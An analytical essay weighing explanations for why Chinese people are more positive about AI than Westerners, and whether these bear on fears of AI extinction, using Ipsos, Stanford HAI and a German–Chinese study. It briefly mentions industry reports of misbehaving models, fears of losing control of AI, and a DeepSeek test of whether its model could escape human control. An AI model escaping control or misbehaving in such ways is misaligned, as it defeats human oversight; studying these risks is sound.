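Commentators mostly attribute the gap between Chinese and Western attitudes to culture, recent economic growth, fear of being left behind, and trust in a strong state whose AI companies are still behind America's. Most of these explanations are about why people in China like AI products. They do less to explain why anybody would doubt that AI could end humanity, and it is less certain that China and the West differ on that at all.

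Nobody has tested the four explanations against each other. But each makes a prediction about what people in other countries think, or about how Chinese opinion will change as AI improves, and some of these predictions have already failed.

### Culture

Song Bing, who has led the Berggruen Institute's China centre in Beijing, argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought separate humans from the rest of the world less sharply than Western thought does. Confucians describe heaven, earth and humanity as parts of one order. Daoists advise people to follow nature, and Buddhists extend compassion to every being that can suffer. Someone who grew up with these ideas may see an intelligent machine as one more kind of being to live alongside.

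Bertrand (2026) says in *What's left for us after AI?* that Chinese tradition never put intelligence at the core of being human, whereas Westerners named their species *Homo sapiens*, "wise man". If intelligence is what makes people human, a more intelligent machine is a rival. Lily Kuo's article in *The Straits Times* similarly contrasts a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with apocalyptic Western views.

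This explanation could apply to extinction as well as to products. In the extinction argument, a powerful AI competes with people for resources and control, which may not convince someone who doesn't think of machines as rivals. But the same philosophy can make the danger look worse. Zeng Yi thinks a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants, which is easier to believe if humans have no special place in the universe. Zhao Tingyang, a prominent philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has written that trying to make AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake" (quoted by Bertrand).

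If philosophy explains the gap, Japan and South Korea should resemble China, because they share much of its Confucian and Buddhist heritage. The table compares several countries in Asia and the Pacific. The figures on excitement and nervousness come from the Ipsos AI Monitor (2026), and those on trust come from Ipsos's 2025 survey, as reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Country | Excited about AI | Nervous about AI | Trust their government to regulate AI |
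|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | Much less than in India | Not in the chart |
| India | 79% | 63% | 65% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | 70% |
| Indonesia | 76% | Much less than in India | 76% |
| South Korea | 74% | Much less than in India | 46% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | 73% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | 81% |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | Not in the chart |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | 46% |

South Korea fits the prediction, but Japan doesn't. In 2025, people in Japan were consistently among the least likely of those in any country surveyed to agree with Ipsos's statements about AI, according to Stanford HAI. This is only moderate evidence against the cultural explanation, because Japanese respondents may be reluctant to commit themselves either way. When another Ipsos survey asked about AI companions, 18 percent of Japanese respondents answered "don't know", nearly double the global average.

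Singapore and Indonesia are evidence against the idea that Confucian and Daoist traditions explain China's excitement about AI. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnically Chinese, yet Singaporeans are much less excited about AI than people in China, and more than half are nervous about it. Indonesia is mostly Muslim and has little Confucian or Daoist tradition, but its people are nearly as excited as people in China.

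Expectations about jobs fit the cultural prediction better. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60 percent of people in Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67 percent of Americans expected the opposite. But Nigerians and Mexicans were as optimistic as the Japanese, so this optimism doesn't depend on East Asian philosophy.

Culture also changes too slowly to explain why optimism about AI products rose by 9 percentage points in China and 12 in Germany between 2022 and 2025. Philosophy might still help to explain why optimism was already higher in China in 2022.

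### A German–Chinese study of 71 imagined futures

The most detailed direct comparison between China and a Western country is a small study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). It used 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from flying planes to destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely they were, how risky they would be for the participant personally, how beneficial they would be, and how good or bad they would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

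| Rating | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, average of all statements | +12 | +22 |
| Risky, average of all statements | +4 | +18 |
| Beneficial, average of all statements | +22 | +7 |
| Good overall, average of all statements | +20 | −12 |
| Likely that AI "destroys humanity" | −19 | −54 |
| Likely that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans" | −37 | 0 |

The Chinese participants liked these futures more, which agrees with the big polls. They also thought it less unlikely than the Germans did that AI would destroy humanity, but more unlikely that people would lose control of it. One possible explanation is that they imagined people using AI to kill everyone.

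Those two rows are too uncertain to build on, though. The 60 Chinese and 52 German participants rated 15 statements each, so only about a dozen people per country rated any one statement. Individual answers about likelihood had a standard deviation of roughly 63 points. The margin of error on a difference between the countries is therefore about 50 points (1.96 × 63 × √(1/12 + 1/12)), which is larger than the gaps of 35 and 37 points in those rows.

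Other odd-looking rows confirm that the numbers are unreliable. The Germans rated the destruction of humanity as a fairly low personal risk (−21) but AI that "increases social justice" as an extremely high one (+83). Some of them may have misread the scale, or a few unusual answers may have skewed the average.

The overall averages are more reliable because they combine many statements, but they still compare two groups recruited through the researchers' own networks. A Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Women made up 41 of the 60 Chinese participants and 21 of the 52 Germans. Six of the Chinese participants had doctorates and none of the Germans did. On a standard questionnaire about positive attitudes to AI, the two groups scored almost the same (4.34 and 4.32), so even the difference in optimism depends on how the researchers asked.

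The study contains a hint about causes. Ratings of risk and benefit accounted for 84 percent of the variation in how good the Germans thought the statements were, but only 63 percent for the Chinese. When a statement's risk and benefit ratings were both neutral, the Chinese leaned slightly positive about it, while the Germans leaned slightly negative. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government might be the missing factor, but they didn't measure it. They did measure trust in other people, which was the same in both groups.

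They also used nationality as a stand-in for culture, so their results can't separate the influence of Confucianism from that of economic growth or state media. They cite a larger study by S. Wang (2025), which covered 20 countries and included measures of national culture. It found that attitudes to AI depended mainly on characteristics such as age, sex and education.

### Growth and everyday use

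Many older people in China have seen their lives improve as new technology arrived. The writer Afra Wang describes a grandmother who once walked five hours to get a clock so the children could get to school on time, and who now has a smartphone and shops online. To people with such memories, AI looks like another turn of "a wheel that has only ever spun forward", in a passage quoted by The New York Times.

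AI is also visibly useful in Chinese cities. The newspaper describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen of them, medical chatbots that help patients avoid long hospital queues, and assistants inside map and shopping apps. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, says people feel positive because AI already helps them with many things.

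If growth explains the optimism, people in other fast-growing countries should share it, and they do. In 2024, 80 percent of Indonesians and 77 percent of Thais saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, close to China's 83 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Indians are now nearly as excited about AI as Chinese people are. An eight-country survey by Kelley and colleagues, which Brauner and colleagues cite, found the same pattern before ChatGPT was released. Excitement was the main response in India, Brazil and Nigeria, while worry was the main response in the United States, Canada and Australia.

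Economic growth also explains the contrast between South Korea and Japan better than culture does. A 65-year-old South Korean was born in a very poor country and now lives in a rich one, while a 35-year-old in Japan has lived through decades of almost no growth. Singapore fits this explanation less well, because it became rich just as dramatically as South Korea but its people are more nervous about AI.

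Economic growth explains excitement about AI much better than it explains calm. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, nervousness rose more in India than in any other country, by 14 percentage points in a year, while excitement there rose by only 2. A growing economy evidently doesn't stop people from worrying. China differs from India and Thailand mainly in that fewer of its people are nervous, which growth alone can't explain.

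Daily use of AI explains the difference less well than growth does. Stanford HAI reports that, across whole populations, AI adoption rises strongly with a country's income per person. If using AI made people optimistic, the richest countries should be the most optimistic, but most of them are among the least. Workplace figures fit the explanation better, since over 80 percent of employees in China and India use AI regularly, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. However, these figures come from an online survey, which can overrepresent educated city dwellers in poorer countries.

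Survey results weaken the case that using AI makes people optimistic about it. In Ipsos's 2022 survey, conducted before ChatGPT came out, 78 percent of Chinese respondents already saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. More than 60 percent of American adults now say they interact with AI at least several times a week, but this hasn't made Americans enthusiastic about it. Where use and optimism go together, optimists may be quicker to try the products.

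None of this bears much on extinction. A lifetime of helpful inventions might lead someone to assume the next one will be too, but the case for worrying about superintelligence is that it would differ from every earlier invention. A poll on extinction in India would help test whether growth makes people dismiss the danger. If it does, Indians should dismiss it about as readily as the Chinese do.

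### Fear of being left behind

People may also rush to adopt a technology because they are afraid of it. *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, traces this reaction to the 1990s, when China exposed its state-owned factories to the market.

In 1997 the Chinese government decided to consolidate the most important state enterprises and let the others restructure, merge or collapse. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. The northeastern province of Liaoning was laying off nearly 1,700 people a day. In Tiexi, an industrial district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. They often lost more than wages, because the *danwei*, or work unit, had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare.

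The government set up retraining centres, allowances and tax breaks, but the money was too little and often didn't reach the workers. In one case an official embezzled the subsidies of 556 laid-off workers. Meanwhile, parts of the southeast were booming. The economy of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001.

Neighbours' fortunes diverged so quickly that many people blamed those who fell behind, deciding that anyone still out of work must be lazy or unskilled. Official language about self-improvement encouraged this view. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality. People believe they must take any opportunity now, because there won't be another and nobody will help those who miss it.

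In Qian's account the bus has changed several times since. Around 2000 it was English, which tens of thousands of people practised by shouting phrases together in stadiums. In the late 2010s it was coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands, including retirees, queued outside technology companies for engineers to install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones.

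*The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes a similar scene in a living room near Hangzhou in May, where a host barely past 20 taught ten young professionals to build websites and apps with AI. They first had to learn how to get round OpenAI's block on Chinese users. Many people like them work for themselves, in what they call one-person companies. The article puts unemployment in their generation at 18.9 percent.

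Qian's criticism of the polls is persuasive. A respondent might say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks in the same way that a Chinese parent in 2000 would have called English beneficial. The parent meant that English was important and that a child would suffer without it, but may never have enjoyed or even used the language. Someone who "accepts" AI may only have concluded that they cannot refuse it. Qian compares the 95 percent who are willing to accept AI with the 49 percent who believe it will replace jobs.

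The historical part of the argument is harder to support. If anxiety drives Chinese adoption, people in China should be nervous as well as excited. In Stanford HAI's data for 2025, fewer than half of respondents in China said AI products made them nervous. China was also among the countries with the most positive expectations about AI's effect on jobs. Qian could reply that people who see no alternative learn not to admit they are nervous, even to themselves. That may be true, but if calm answers count as evidence of hidden fear, no survey of this kind could disprove the explanation.

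Comparing regions would test the essay's explanation more fairly. The layoffs hit the northeast hardest, so if the explanation is right, people in the northeastern province of Liaoning should be as eager to adopt AI as people of the same age and education in Guangdong, around the Pearl River Delta, but more anxious about it. One extra question in the Tsinghua centre's national survey, which already sets quotas by region, could check this. The essay contains no such comparison, and it doesn't link individuals' experience of layoffs to their attitudes to AI.

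Some of its examples are also weaker than they sound. The 250,000 people who bought courses are fewer than 1 in 5,000 of China's population. The young people in the Hangzhou living room were infants or not yet born at the height of the layoffs, and high youth unemployment is a simpler reason for them to be learning AI. Indians and Indonesians are also excited about AI but never lived through the collapse of the *danwei*. Qian accepts that part of the Chinese enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who did well out of the 1990s. The essay probably describes a real motive, but it doesn't show how many people have it.

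The fear of losing a job also has nothing to do with extinction. Someone who queues for OpenClaw out of that fear may think that AI will end humanity, or may never have considered it. If anything, believing that nobody can stop a technology makes the possibility that it is deadly more frightening.

### Trust in the state

Another possible reason Chinese people are relaxed is that they expect the government to keep AI under control. According to *Mandate of AI*, a newsletter essay, in Silicon Valley the industry decides what the future will look like, whereas in China the state decides and the AI industry is one of its instruments. Americans who dislike AI companies' plans may feel that nobody is in charge of the companies. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries in Stanford HAI's chart.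 A Pew survey with different wording found 44 percent.

Research elsewhere gives this some support. Brauner and colleagues cite three studies in which people who trusted their government more also viewed AI more positively. But the Ipsos chart doesn't include China, and trust there is hard to measure because, as Lawfare reports, reprisals have made public criticism rare.

Other countries can still provide a rough test. Seven of those in the table above have figures for both trust and excitement, and the correlation between the two is about 0.4 with Australia included and about −0.4 without it. It turns negative because Singaporeans trust their government most and are the least excited of the remaining six. South Koreans trust theirs no more than Australians do and are twice as likely to be excited. Seven countries are too few to prove anything, and the two sets of figures are a year apart,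 but trust is clearly neither sufficient nor necessary for enthusiasm.

The rush to install OpenClaw also fits poorly with this explanation. The Chinese government warned several times that the agent was a security risk, but people installed it anyway. If they were relaxed about AI because they relied on the government's judgement, they would probably have listened. They might have assumed that the state would step in if things went badly wrong, but that is closer to complacency than to trust.

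Trust in the state could also make people doubt that AI could end humanity. Someone who thinks the Chinese government can always shut an AI down has a reason to think a loss of control would not be permanent. But trust could also have the opposite effect, because Chinese officials have been warning about loss of control more openly each year, and people who trust them will probably start to worry.

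### Distance from the frontier

Chinese developers may also worry less because they haven't yet built anything frightening, as Eric Xu of Huawei suggested. If so, Chinese concern should rise as Chinese models improve and incidents occur.

Chinese officials have become more concerned about AI's risks. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the launch of China's AI safety association a "pivotal moment" for how the country governs frontier AI. The launch came soon after DeepSeek's R1 model had persuaded many people that Chinese labs were catching up, though the planning must have begun earlier. The warnings in the official safety framework became stronger in September 2025 and again in September 2026.

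Xi Jinping's own statements followed a similar course. In January 2026 he warned of loss of control in a Politburo discussion of future technologies in general. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, his July speech contained his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. The article doubts that this shows concern about alignment as international safety researchers use the word. It does see one possible sign of such concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), since the inherent ones might include flaws in how a model works.

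Better Chinese models may not explain any of this. The worst incidents of 2026 involved American systems, and Chinese officials could follow them in the news. By August, the hacking incidents had made Americans more anxious, while China still generally saw AI as manageable, according to Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, a summary of a New York Times article. That fits Xu's idea, because the incidents were mostly American. But the new edition of the framework came out a few weeks later and cited industry reports of misbehaving models in general. Its drafters could have learned to worry from OpenAI's mistakes, even if China had come no closer to the frontier.

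Incidents affecting China would help show which of the two possibilities is right, but there have been few so far. In September 2026 a small Californian security company called Calif published a simulation of a major breach of WeChat, showing how attackers might use AI tools against an app that hundreds of millions of Chinese people rely on every day. Thorbecke, who describes the simulation in a Straits Times column, thinks it was enough to seriously worry officials in Beijing. WeChat's owner, Tencent, had already dealt with the risk. The simulation showed what people could do with AI, so it would be a reason to worry more about hackers than about AI acting by itself.

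The Chinese public shows no sign of the predicted change. Agreement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose again in 2025, while Chinese models improved enormously, and 83 percent of people in China were excited about AI in 2026. There were some signs of caution early that year. The New York Times reports that the founder of a leading Chinese video game developer warned of "unprecedented challenges" to intellectual property law, and that a feminist group complained about tutorials for making sexual deepfakes. The government was also preparing a plan for AI's effects on employment. These worries are about how people use AI, and could arise without models near the frontier.

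Distance from the frontier of AI development is unlikely to explain the difference in public opinion. The models that alarm researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic run inside those companies, where ordinary Americans can't see them any better than ordinary Chinese people can. About two-thirds of people in Australia and New Zealand are nervous about AI, although neither country has a company at the frontier and both are much further than China from building a dangerous model.

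The explanation doesn't account for the scientists' views either. Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao were worried when Chinese models were further behind than they are now, and they reached their conclusions largely by argument. The explanation works best for the Chinese developers Xu was talking about, who judge the danger by what their own models do. Even for them the evidence is thin. DeepSeek paid for a test of whether its model could escape human control, as the prediction would suggest, but that is only one company.

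### Which explanations bear on extinction

The explanations differ on which step of the extinction argument, if any, people would reject. Researchers could therefore tell the explanations apart by asking people about each step separately.

| Explanation | Could it explain liking AI products? | Which step of the extinction argument would it weaken? | Survey answer that would support this |
|---|---|---|---|
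| Culture | Yes | AI would come into conflict with people | "Superintelligence is likely, but it would live peacefully with us" |
| Growth and daily use | Yes, growth more than use | None directly | "New technology has always turned out well" |
| Fear of being left behind | Yes, though it would be wrong to call this enthusiasm | None | "I use AI because I can't afford not to" |
| Trust in the state | Yes, but the evidence is mixed | People would never regain control | "The government could shut it down" |
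| Distance from the frontier | Hardly | Dangerous AI is coming soon | "It may be dangerous one day, but not yet" |

Most respondents in Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey said that strong AI could live in harmony with humans. But most also saw an existential risk, so the hope of harmony evidently did not remove the fear for many of them.

A 2022 study by Sindermann and colleagues suggests that liking and fearing AI can have separate causes. According to Brauner and colleagues, its Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than its German participants did but were not measurably less afraid of it. If that is typical, the popular explanations may account well for why the Chinese accept AI but leave their fears, including any fear of extinction, largely unexplained.
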